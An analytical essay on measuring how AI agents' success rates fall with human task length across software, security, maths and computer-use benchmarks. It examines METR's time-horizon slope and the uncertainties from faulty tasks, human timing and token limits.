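Among models that solve between 40% and 75% of all tasks, slopes range from about 0.4 to 0.7 and average 0.5, close to METR's figure. Among models that solve more than 75%, slopes shrink towards zero. At a slope of 0.5, a model that solves 97% of the shortest tasks should solve about 73% of those that take 1 to 4 hours, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98%. The band above 4 hours contains only three tasks, so it adds almost no evidence.

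Faulty tasks could explain much of this flattening. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) examined issues that the best agents had failed to solve and estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark is invalid, for example because the tests reject reasonable fixes. Most of the apparent change would disappear if 5% of tasks in every band were impossible. The slopes would then be 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.8.

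This explanation doesn't hold for the newest models, because they solve more than 95% of the tasks. They may have learned some of the fixes in training. Brand and Denain consider this a high risk because the projects are public and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Memorisation would flatten the curve, since a long fix need not be much harder to recall than a short one. Claude Opus 5 also failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, which is too few to measure a slope.

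The human times are a bigger problem. Kwa and colleagues' contractors took about 33 minutes on four tasks from the shortest band and about 132 minutes on two from the 1-to-4-hour band. If those times were typical, the bands would be only two doublings apart and GPT-5's slope would be 1.35, about as steep as its slope on LiveCodeBench, but six tasks are far too few to settle this. The order of the bands seems right, since Brand and Denain found that the original fixes changed an average of 5, 14 and 50 lines of code in successive bands.

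The scores also suggest that 4 minutes is too low an estimate for a typical fix in the shortest band. GPT-5's log-odds of success fall by 0.35 per doubling of task length between the first two bands and by 0.83 between the next two. If the shortest fixes typically took about 13 minutes, the slope would be 0.83 throughout. Alternatively, success may really fall more slowly among short tasks, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's suite.

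Time estimates for an engineer who knows the code may also poorly predict how hard a task is for an agent. Three issues in METR's software took its maintainers five minutes each. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.88 and 0.85 out of 1 on two of them and 0 on the third, which required adding simple comments to ten files. Outside contractors took between 69 and 93 minutes on the three issues, so their times didn't explain the difference either.

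The scaffold also affects the slope, though less than the uncertainty about task times does. GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the shortest tasks in the simple scaffold but 86 to 87% in two commercial ones, while its success on the 1-to-4-hour tasks changed little. Its slope was 0.49 in the simple scaffold and about 0.4 in the commercial ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also reports that scores rose significantly after a February 2026 upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits.

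Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs new models on it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them. The tests seem to reject good fixes only rarely, having done so for one issue in a sample of 27. If maintainers reject fixes for long tasks more often than fixes for short ones, the rate of usable fixes falls more steeply with task length than the rate of passing fixes.

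### Price as a substitute for time

SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance software jobs paying over $1 million in total. METR found no significant correlation between o1's success on a job and the job's price range, which might be expected to rise with the time a human needs. This surprised METR, because the skills involved seem close to those that HCAST and SWE-bench Verified test.

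A price also depends on how urgently a client needs the work and what the freelancer charges per hour. Two jobs at the same price can therefore take very different amounts of time, which would hide even a strong effect of length. Length may also matter little for these particular jobs. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how long the jobs take humans. The result covers only one model, so it is a good reason not to calculate horizons in dollars but weak evidence about how steeply success falls with task length in software. METR recommends reporting the share of the money an agent earns or its average success rate.

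### Tasks of many hours

METR's enlarged suite is the main source of results on software tasks that take a working day or more. Adding long tasks made the estimates more precise, lowering the upper error bar for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

The human times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates, but exaggerated estimates don't seem to explain the results. When METR counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10 to 15%. However, this check doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task listed as six hours.

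Newer benchmarks include longer work but provide less evidence about the slope. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes an April 2026 announcement by the research group Epoch AI that Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own in Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer weeks. If it would take 80 hours, then with the 12-hour horizon that METR measured, the model's chance of success would be about 25% at a slope of 0.4 and 16% at a slope of 0.6. A single success is consistent with either slope. Measuring the slope at this length would require many tasks with known human times, including some that the models fail.

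### Which software slopes are reliable

METR's slope is the best supported for software, at about 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks of roughly 4 minutes to 8 hours, though it covers a mixture of software and other technical work. On SWE-bench Verified, models in the middle of the range have a similar slope from about 4 minutes to 2 hours, but only if the annotators' times are right. A modest correction to the shortest time band raises the slope to about 0.8.

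LiveCodeBench covers problems that take roughly 4 to 80 minutes. Success is clearly much lower on the hard problems than on the easy ones, but the slope estimate depends on one person's solving times and on how human failures are counted. Its slope of 1.4 is therefore much less certain than METR's 0.6. No software slope is well measured for tasks longer than about eight hours.

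## Machine-learning research and cybersecurity

METR's slope of about 0.6 comes from a suite that mixes several subjects, and the mix changes as the tasks get longer.

| Human time | Where the tasks come from | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 seconds | 66 single-step tasks | Software |
| 1 minute to 1 hour | HCAST | Software, machine learning, security, reasoning |
| 1 to 4 hours | HCAST (14 tasks in the original suite) | Mostly security and machine learning |
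| About 8 hours | HCAST and RE-Bench | Mixed, plus seven machine-learning research problems |
| Up to 30 hours | HCAST | Mixed |

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's task suite, points out that only 14 of the original tasks take people between one and four hours. Most HCAST tasks of about that length involve either machine-learning engineering or security contests in which competitors look for hidden text in a deliberately flawed system. The leading models of 2025 had 50% horizons between about one and five hours, so their success curves crossed 50% at task lengths where the suite had few ordinary software tasks. One of the original METR paper's authors replied that the limited number and distribution of tasks was near the top of his list of reasons people overrate time horizons.

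A few tasks can greatly affect a model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but its fitted 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that take two to four hours. Most of those six were security contests. The critique suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on security skills because attackers could also use them.

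Chance is also a plausible explanation. With a 59-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, the model should succeed on about 28% of tasks in the middle of the two-to-four-hour band, and it would fail six out of six such tasks about 13% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 later did worse on tasks in that band than on longer ones, which makes chance alone less likely. But the band contains so few tasks that two or three unusually hard ones could produce the same dip, whatever their subject.

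### How a change of subject can steepen the curve

Suppose the log-odds of success fall by 0.4 with each doubling of task length in both software and security, but security tasks are harder for agents at every length. If 80% of the short tasks are software and 80% of the long ones are security, the pooled curve is steeper than the curve for either domain.

| Tasks | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 4 hours | Slope |
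|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 77% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Security | 50% | 17% | 0.40 |
| Pooled, with the mix changing | 71% | 21% | 0.55 |

More than a quarter of the pooled slope in this example is unrelated to length. If the longest tasks come from a subject that agents are good at, the pooled curve will instead be too shallow.

In a refit posted in the discussion below *How to game the METR plot*, the success rate averaged over models falls by 7.2 percentage points per doubling of human time across the whole original suite. It falls by 7.6 points without the single-step software tasks, and by 7.7 when RE-Bench is removed too. So the slope doesn't come from having pure software among the shortest tasks and machine-learning research among the longest. The refit doesn't settle whether the mix of subjects within HCAST, which includes the security contests, affects the slope.

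Task length explained 83% of the variation in average success across the full suite but only 51% without the single-step tasks. A METR researcher replied that the correlation weakens whenever the range of lengths shrinks. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain none of the variation, however strongly it affected success in general. A single subject whose tasks span only a few doublings in length will therefore show a weak correlation even if success falls with length at the normal rate.

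The direct test would be to fit a separate curve for each subject. METR's published task data allow this in principle, but splitting 14 tasks between three subjects leaves an average of fewer than five each. With five tasks, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 22 points, which is more than the drop from doubling task length at METR's slope. Running the agents more often would barely help, because repeated runs at the same task usually have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and success depended only on task length. Subject may explain some of this gap, but their model adjusts for task families and has no separate term for subject.

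### Who did the timing

METR says that the contractors whose completion times it used for software tasks had more experience than those for machine-learning or security tasks. Less experienced people usually take longer, so the machine-learning and security tasks may look longer than they would if equally experienced people had done them.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in task times as big as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. Suppose the times for security tasks are too long by that factor and the times for software tasks are right. A 15-minute software task and a four-hour security task would then be 2.8 doublings apart instead of four, and a measured slope of 0.6 between them should be about 0.86.

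This error would make the pooled slope too shallow, while harder subjects at the long end would make it too steep. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to assume that they cancel. ErnestScribbler also suggests that the timing could be wrong in the opposite direction, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. Their faster times would compress the long end of the axis and steepen the curve. He could not test this and asked METR for the data.

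### RE-Bench and the value of more time

The seven RE-Bench problems, which METR released in 2024, are open-ended tasks such as making a training program run faster without changing its result. Each attempt receives a graded score, on a scale where the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. People and agents get the same time budget.

The original study compared the best agents of the time with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents worked quickly at first but gained little from extra time, while the experts started slowly and kept improving.

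The RE-Bench comparison keeps the same seven problems while increasing the time allowed, and scores generally rise for both people and agents. A success curve also has hours on the horizontal axis, but there they measure the length of the task. The experts overtook the agents at about eight hours, but this doesn't mean the agents had an eight-hour horizon, because an agent could lead at two hours with a score far too low to count as finishing the job.

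In the METR suite, a RE-Bench run counts as a success only if it reaches the average human score. An agent that always scores just below that average fails every time, and a small improvement can turn all those failures into successes. Scoring the same runs against a lower threshold would raise the success rate on the suite's longer tasks and flatten the fitted curve.

RE-Bench alone also can't show how steeply success falls with task length in machine-learning research, because its seven problems are all about the same length. Measuring that would require similar research problems that take people 30 minutes, two hours and several days, all with the same standard of success. HCAST has shorter machine-learning tasks, but training a simple classifier to a fixed accuracy is a different kind of work from solving an open-ended research problem. Comparing the two would again mix the effect of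 task length with the effect of the kind of work, even though both count as machine learning.

### Longer tasks and judgement in METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR replaced much of this evidence with new evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

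Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on the tasks with checkable answers, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week. However, most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. If the estimates for the longest tasks are twice as long as they should be, while those for day-long tasks are right, success will appear to fall less steeply with task length than it does.

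The results on judgement look very different. In one task, models designed evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff considered none of the designs good enough to use. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar", though, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

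Newsroom America links the gap to training. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

Failures on judgement tasks may have little to do with task length. Judging a philosophical argument can take a person far less time than a week of programming, yet models can finish the programming and still judge the argument poorly. If METR fitted one curve to its coding tasks and short judgement tasks together, the added failures at the short end would flatten the curve. Long judgement tasks, such as designing a whole evaluation, would add failures at the long end and steepen it. The fitted slope would therefore depend on which judgement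 tasks METR chose. METR so far has too few judgement tasks to fit a separate curve for them.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap extends to everyday technical work. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on the checkable tasks in METR's original suite. The investor Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons on real work. According to Faisal, Naam's estimates were about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart instead gives about 5 and 11 hours, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

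A gap that large could mean that agents are much worse at real work of every length, but it could also come from a shallower slope. With the Google figures, for example, if METR's tasks have an 80% horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.6, their 50% horizon is about 25 hours. If real work had the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of nine minutes, its slope would be 0.19. Agents would then be equally likely to succeed on 25-hour jobs of either kind, and the main difference would be that they failed more often on short real jobs. The 80% horizons alone aren't enough to tell whether the curve for real work is shallower, has shifted toward shorter tasks, or both.

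### Cybersecurity, from six minutes to ten hours

Published horizons for cybersecurity vary even more. In mid-2025 an independent software engineer repeated METR's method on 552 security tasks and found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models, about a tenth of METR's figure at the time. In 2026 Lyptus Research put the horizon at about three hours, or 10.5 hours when models could use more tokens (the small chunks of text they read and write) on each task. Models improved a great deal between the two estimates, but differences in measurement could also have changed the results by large factors.

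The six-minute figure came from five collections of tasks:

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short command-line tasks | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Estimates, with some timed |
| Turning instructions into commands | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| Contests for beginners | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
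| University contests | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimates made with AI help |
| International contests | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | Mostly the first team to solve each problem |

As on METR's suite, the kind of work changes with task length. Nearly all tasks under ten seconds involve a command or part of one, and all tasks over ten minutes are contest problems. Success may therefore fall partly because the longer tasks require exploring an unfamiliar system rather than recalling a command. During that exploration, one wrong step can ruin an attempt, and the agent gets little feedback.

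Each model also tried each task only once, and relatively few tasks took longer than ten minutes. OpenAI's small o4-mini model came out slightly ahead of its larger o3, probably by luck. Differences in slope between individual models would be at least as unreliable, because a slope depends even more than a six-minute horizon on the few long tasks.

### Fast competitors and typical experts

The security estimate measures a task's length by how long the first team in an international contest took to solve it, and that team is usually much faster than an ordinary professional. METR averages the times of successful attempts by people it hires. If typical experts need five times as long as the winning teams on every task, a six-minute horizon in winners' time is a 30-minute horizon in experts' time. That alone would account for most of the tenfold gap between the security estimate and METR's.

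Correcting the slope is less simple, because only the contest times depend on fast competitors. The estimates for the two easier sets of contests used problems from the international set as reference points, so they probably share its bias, but the times for the very short tasks don't. Suppose a command-line task is correctly listed at one minute, but a contest problem listed at one hour would take a typical expert five hours. The two tasks are 5.9 doublings apart on the recorded scale and 8.2 on the corrected one, so a slope of 0.6 would shrink to 0.43.

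Winning times can also be too long, because they usually run from the start of the contest and a team may work on other problems first. Teams split the work among several people, so a problem that took three people an hour each could represent one to three hours of work for one person, depending on how well they could divide it.

The winner's time also leaves out failed attempts, though many contest teams never solve the hardest problems. On METR's suite, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The change could be larger for contests, where organisers choose some problems because most competitors will fail them.

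### What a larger token budget does to the slope

In the 2025 estimate, agents could use a tool, for example to run a command, at most 15 times on the beginners' contests and 25 times on the harder ones. An agent that needs 40 commands to solve a problem will fail under either limit. Longer tasks usually need more actions, so a tight limit makes success fall more steeply with task length.

In Lyptus Research's results, a larger budget raised the horizon from 3 hours to 10.5 hours, or 1.8 doublings. If the larger budget shifted the whole curve to the right without changing its slope, and that slope were 0.6, the chance of success on a three-hour task would rise from 50% to 75%. Success rates on shorter tasks would rise too.

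A larger budget does not help an agent on a 15-minute task that it already finishes within the small budget. With a slope of 0.6 and a horizon of three hours, the agent succeeds on about 90% of 15-minute tasks. If that rate stays the same while the horizon rises to 10.5 hours, the slope falls to 0.40. The horizon could rise by the same amount with no change in slope, so distinguishing the two cases requires success rates at several task lengths under each budget.

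Limits on actions, tokens or time also affect comparisons between domains. Success can fall more steeply on a security benchmark with a strict limit than on a software benchmark with a generous one, even if the agents lose ability with task length at the same rate in both. METR also sets token and time limits, but it checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. Its slope is therefore less likely to reflect agents reaching a limit than a slope measured with a fixed limit of 25 actions.

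## Mathematics and science questions

Exam questions in maths and science avoid some of the difficulties of security contests because each question contains what the agent needs and its answer can be checked against a number or a letter. METR used two sets of contest maths questions, Mock AIME and MATH, and the four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond. On Mock AIME, the slope of success against the time humans need was similar for weak and strong models. On GPQA Diamond, success fell clearly with human time for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR did not give numbers for these slopes.

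With the borrowed slope of 0.6, the best models' horizons on MATH were in the same range as on METR's other reasoning and software benchmarks, from about 50 to over 200 minutes. Most of the problems probably take people a few minutes, so these horizons are extrapolations. If a typical problem takes two minutes and a model solves 97% of the problems, its horizon is 111 minutes at a slope of 0.6 and 15 minutes at a slope of 1.2. If the model solves 98%, its horizon at a slope of 0.6 rises to about three hours.

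### Counting human failures as length

METR adjusts question lengths for human failures, assuming that only 10% of people solve the last Mock AIME question. This widens the range of lengths from 2.3 doublings to 5.6, so more than half of the range reflects how often people fail.

The table shows how this affects the slope for a hypothetical model that solves the first question 95% of the time and the last 40% of the time. Its log-odds of success fall by 3.35 from the first question to the last, regardless of how the questions are timed.

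| Length of a question | Spread in doublings | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Time ÷ success rate, if 10% solve the last question | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Time ÷ success rate, if 80% solve the last question | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The bottom row represents a group of top contestants. The same answers from the same model can therefore give either METR's usual slope or one more than twice as steep, depending on which people serve as the baseline.

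Some correction is reasonable. If only one contestant in ten can solve question 15, the 24 minutes that person takes is weak evidence of how long the other nine would need. But people also fail late questions because the three hours run out, and some of them would succeed with more time. Treating a 10% success rate as a tenfold increase in length therefore probably exaggerates how long the question takes a competent person with no time limit.

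The correction matters less for MATH, where METR adjusted the length of each difficulty level for Kwa's success rate. He made four mistakes in 28 attempts. Even if he had made all four at the hardest level and answered four other questions there correctly, the correction would only double that level's length. For GPQA Diamond, METR used the average of two experts' recorded times without this adjustment, so length doesn't mean the same thing on all three exams.

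### Nearly solved exams

A few faulty questions can explain why the curve on GPQA Diamond looks steep for a weak model and flat for a strong one. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly still fails, however short the question is. Suppose 5% of the questions at every length are like this:

| Model | Short questions | Long questions | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, all questions sound | 60% | 20% | 1.8 |
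| Weak, 5% faulty | 57% | 19% | 1.7 |
| Strong, all questions sound | 99% | 90% | 2.4 |
| Strong, 5% faulty | 94% | 86% | 1.0 |

The faulty questions barely affect the weak model's measured slope, because it fails many sound questions anyway. They reduce the strong model's measured slope by more than half, because most of its failures on short questions come from faults in the exam.

It is unclear how many GPQA Diamond questions are faulty. LabIndex, a site that collects facts about benchmarks, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the 198 questions may be invalid. Direct checks have covered far fewer. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes hand checks of three suspect questions and reports independent evidence that the official answer to one is wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. METR wanted a statistical analysis of individual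 questions to find out whether faulty answers had caused OpenAI's o3-mini's long horizon and shallow slope, but it left this for future work.

By September 2026 the top score was 95.45%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, and the company had stopped running new models on the benchmark. That score leaves about nine failures. Suppose the longer half of the questions typically takes four times as long as the shorter half. If four failures are in the shorter half and five in the longer, the slope is 0.12, which is almost no effect of length. If just two of those failures move to the longer half, the slope is 0.65, which is METR's usual slope.

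Chance failures can flatten the curve in the same way if they are as common on short questions as on long ones, but they aren't always. In a 2025 comparison of contest problems by difficulty rating, Epoch AI found that the best public models solved over 95% of problems rated up to 5. On problems rated 6 to 7, GPT-5 succeeded in just over two thirds of attempts, but it solved every problem at least once in four tries. Its failures were due to chance but concentrated among the harder problems, which makes a curve steeper.

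### Solving times on Project Euler

The best evidence on how AI agents' success at maths varies with human solving time comes from Project Euler. Each problem on this website asks for a single number, which solvers find by combining mathematical insight with programming. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 recent problems by 26 combinations of model and scaffold. The site publishes how long the fastest people took to solve each problem after its release. Holmes and Schmitt used the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the human time and fitted the same kind of curve as METR. The slopes below are calculated from their 50% and 80% horizons.

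| Model | Success rate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 4.3 hours | 1.4 hours | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 3.4 hours | 1.3 hours | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 2.6 hours | 1.3 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 1.8 hours | 44 minutes | 1.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 66% | 43 minutes | 25 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 34 minutes | 14 minutes | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50% | 22 minutes | 14 minutes | 2.0 |

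Across the 17 models that worked without an elaborate solving loop, the median slope is about 1.3, twice METR's. The two models with the highest success rates have the shallowest slopes, as expected near saturation. However, the differences between models are uncertain because there are only 50 problems. For each of the top three models, only three or four problems took people longer than the model's 50% horizon.

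These human times come from very fast solvers, some of whom may have used AI. The clock also starts when a problem appears on the site, so a slow time may belong to someone who started late. Holmes and Schmitt therefore repeated the fit with different sets of times, from the single fastest to the fastest 50. Across that range, GPT-5.4's horizon grew from 2.7 hours to 107, a factor of 40, while its slope fell only from 0.83 to 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6's slope rose from 0.82 to 1.03. The choice of solvers affects the horizon far more than the slope, and most of these slopes stay above 0.6.

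Holmes and Schmitt began their study to test a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that the time AI systems need to find a proof grows much faster with its length than the time people need. They measured the tokens a model uses per correct answer, including those used in failed attempts. For GPT-5.4, each doubling of human time multiplied this number by about 1.6, so token use grew more slowly than human time. The same was true of 20 of the 25 configurations they could fit. They counted only problems that a model solved at least half the time, so the result doesn't cover problems where the model's search fails.

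### Proof length

Other 2026 work measures the length of the mathematics instead of human time. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), success correlated strongly with the size of the problem and with the length of the model's proof. The second correlation is hard to interpret because models sometimes ramble when they are stuck. The longest proof, at 2,045 lines, was wrong. Because the length of a failed proof is partly a result of the failure, it can't be used as the measure of task length in a success curve.

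Task length can also be measured by the amount of surrounding material, which is fixed before the model starts. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) covers theorems from seven projects in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In most of the projects, theorems with more preceding source code were more often unsolved. In the project with the longest files, most theorems with more than 40,000 characters of preceding code were unsolved. But complex theorems also tend to appear in long files, so the amount of code may not be what makes them harder, and nobody measured how long people take to prove them.

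### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark includes problems that take much longer. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4 contains 43 exceptionally difficult problems. There is no published slope of success against problem length, since these times are general descriptions and not measurements for each problem.

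In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. This is a drop of 0.49 in its log-odds of success. If Tier 4 problems take four times as long, the slope is about 0.24 per doubling of task length, far shallower than on Project Euler. This rough estimate deserves little trust, because Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the problems. All scores rose after it released a corrected version in June 2026, but the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

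Tier 4 can no longer be used to measure how steeply the best models' success falls with task length, because they now solve nearly all of its problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% in September 2026, which on a set this small means it failed one problem.

### Problems nobody had solved

METR's measure of human time doesn't apply to an unsolved problem, because it averages the times of successful attempts and there are none. Dividing by the success rate instead would make the problem infinitely long, because that rate is zero.

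For its benchmark of open research problems, Epoch AI asked for guesses instead. The mathematicians who contributed the problems estimated how long the person best placed to solve each one would have to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that their estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and that the mathematicians warned the estimates might be no better than noise. Some failures on this benchmark will also be unrelated to task length. Epoch AI estimates in *About FrontierMath* that 10–40% of the problems have no solution in the required form.

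An archived copy of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives a guess of 1 to 3 months for the time people would need to solve the problem. Two people then solved it by prompting GPT-5.4 Pro, and in Epoch AI's later tests the standard GPT-5.4 solved it in two of four attempts. The standard model's horizon of 4.3 hours and slope of 0.83 on Project Euler would imply about a 0.6% chance of success on a task that takes people two working months. The guess may have been far too high, or the time a problem takes people may predict little about whether models can solve open research problems. Selection also affects the comparison, because this was the first problem in the set that AI solved and so was probably among the easiest for models.

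*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addressed selection bias by choosing 68 open conjectures in advance, most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other models settled none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra settled five, including a conjecture from 1931 that it disproved in 27 hours of working time.

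Astra's success depended heavily on the conjecture. It settled one in all six attempts and another in all four, but settled none of 56 others in 172 completed attempts. These conjectures can't be ranked by task length using the years they went unsolved, because mathematicians worked hard on some old problems and neglected others. Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, notes that many of the ones AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

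*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), published by Understanding AI, reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Generations of mathematicians had worked on the problem without solving it, so we can't tell from their combined hours how long a person would need to succeed. The proof is also a single success, and by Alpöge's account he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. Calculating a success rate would require a count of comparable problems that AI failed to solve, which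 companies rarely publish. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI researcher who said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success, but did not say how many.

Researchers could still measure a slope for research maths by using problems that people have solved but the models haven't seen. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own work but not published. Those mathematicians could estimate how long each problem took them. In the project's second round, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable proof for 7 of the 10 problems, so measuring a slope would require many more problems, including harder ones.

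## Computer use and web browsing

Desktop and web tasks require an agent to operate software built for people. METR estimated agents' time horizons on OSWorld, which tests them in ordinary desktop programs, and WebArena, which tests them on working copies of websites. In 2025 these horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software development and for maths and science questions. They were doubling about as fast as the others but were about two years behind.

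METR assumed its usual slope of 0.6 for both benchmarks, so these figures show that success is low but not whether it falls more steeply with task length. A horizon 50 times shorter shifts the curve 5.6 doublings of task length to the left without changing its slope.

The 2025 estimate is out of date. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark's official results, listed a top score of 90.2% in August 2026 and 86.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If every task took the median time of about two minutes, Claude Fable 5's horizon would be about 15 minutes at a slope of 0.6 and two hours at a slope of 0.3, so the benchmark is now of little use for estimating the horizon either.

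### Mouse clicks

METR suggested that poor tools might explain the short horizons. OSWorld had found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. An agent that works from screenshots has to choose the exact point to click, so it can pick the right button and still miss. Even a one-minute task needs several clicks, so these errors lower success at every length. If the agent can't recover from them, they also make success fall more steeply with task length, because longer tasks need more clicks.

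Difficulty clicking the right place explains less of the agents' failure on WebArena, where they could read the page's underlying structure and didn't have to find buttons in an image. Their time horizons there were also very short, so they must have had other problems.

By 2026, clicking was no longer the main obstacle. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) examined 150 runs that five web, office and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. Among the genuine failures, poor planning and failure to check the work were more common than errors in carrying out an action. Clicking errors are still among the main ways that current models go wrong, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026).

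### Success by length on OSWorld 2.0

The best evidence on how steeply success falls with task length in computer use comes from OSWorld 2.0, which the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab released in June 2026. It contains 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original OSWorld tasks. About 70% of the workflows take more than an hour.

In one workflow from *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), the agent has to claim travel expenses. It must read the employer's policy, match emailed receipts to bank charges, find an employee number in an old claim and fill in the form. A new email can change the task while the agent is working. The paper describes a run in which the agent took 493 steps across five applications and submitted the claim. It earned 76% of the available credit, losing the rest for details such as missing images in the attachments.

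That run counts as a failure. The workflows average 27 checkpoints, which test the final state of the computer, and an agent must pass all of them to fully complete a workflow. The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the workflows and earned 54.8% partial credit. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and earned 49.5% partial credit, with about a sixth as much output text as Claude.

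The paper also reports how often four models fully completed tasks, grouped by how long the tasks take humans. The slopes in the last column come from fitting a logistic curve to those results, using 30 minutes as the typical task length in the shortest band and the midpoint of the range in the others.

| Model | Under 45 min | 45–90 min | 90–137 min | 137–163 min | 163–360 min | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
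| GPT-5.5 | 24% | 19% | 17% | 5% | 0% | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20% | 19% | 17% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 8% | 10% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0.7 |

These slopes average 0.6, the value METR had assumed. This supports the assumption only weakly, because each band has only 17 to 25 workflows and GPT-5.5 completed only about 15 in total. GPT-5.5's slope could plausibly be from 0.1 to 1.2. The estimate also falls from 0.7 to 0.5 if the shortest workflows typically take 20 minutes instead of 30.

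No model reached 50% success in any band, so the horizons are extrapolations. GPT-5.5's estimated horizon is about 11 minutes, which is shorter than most of the workflows in the benchmark.

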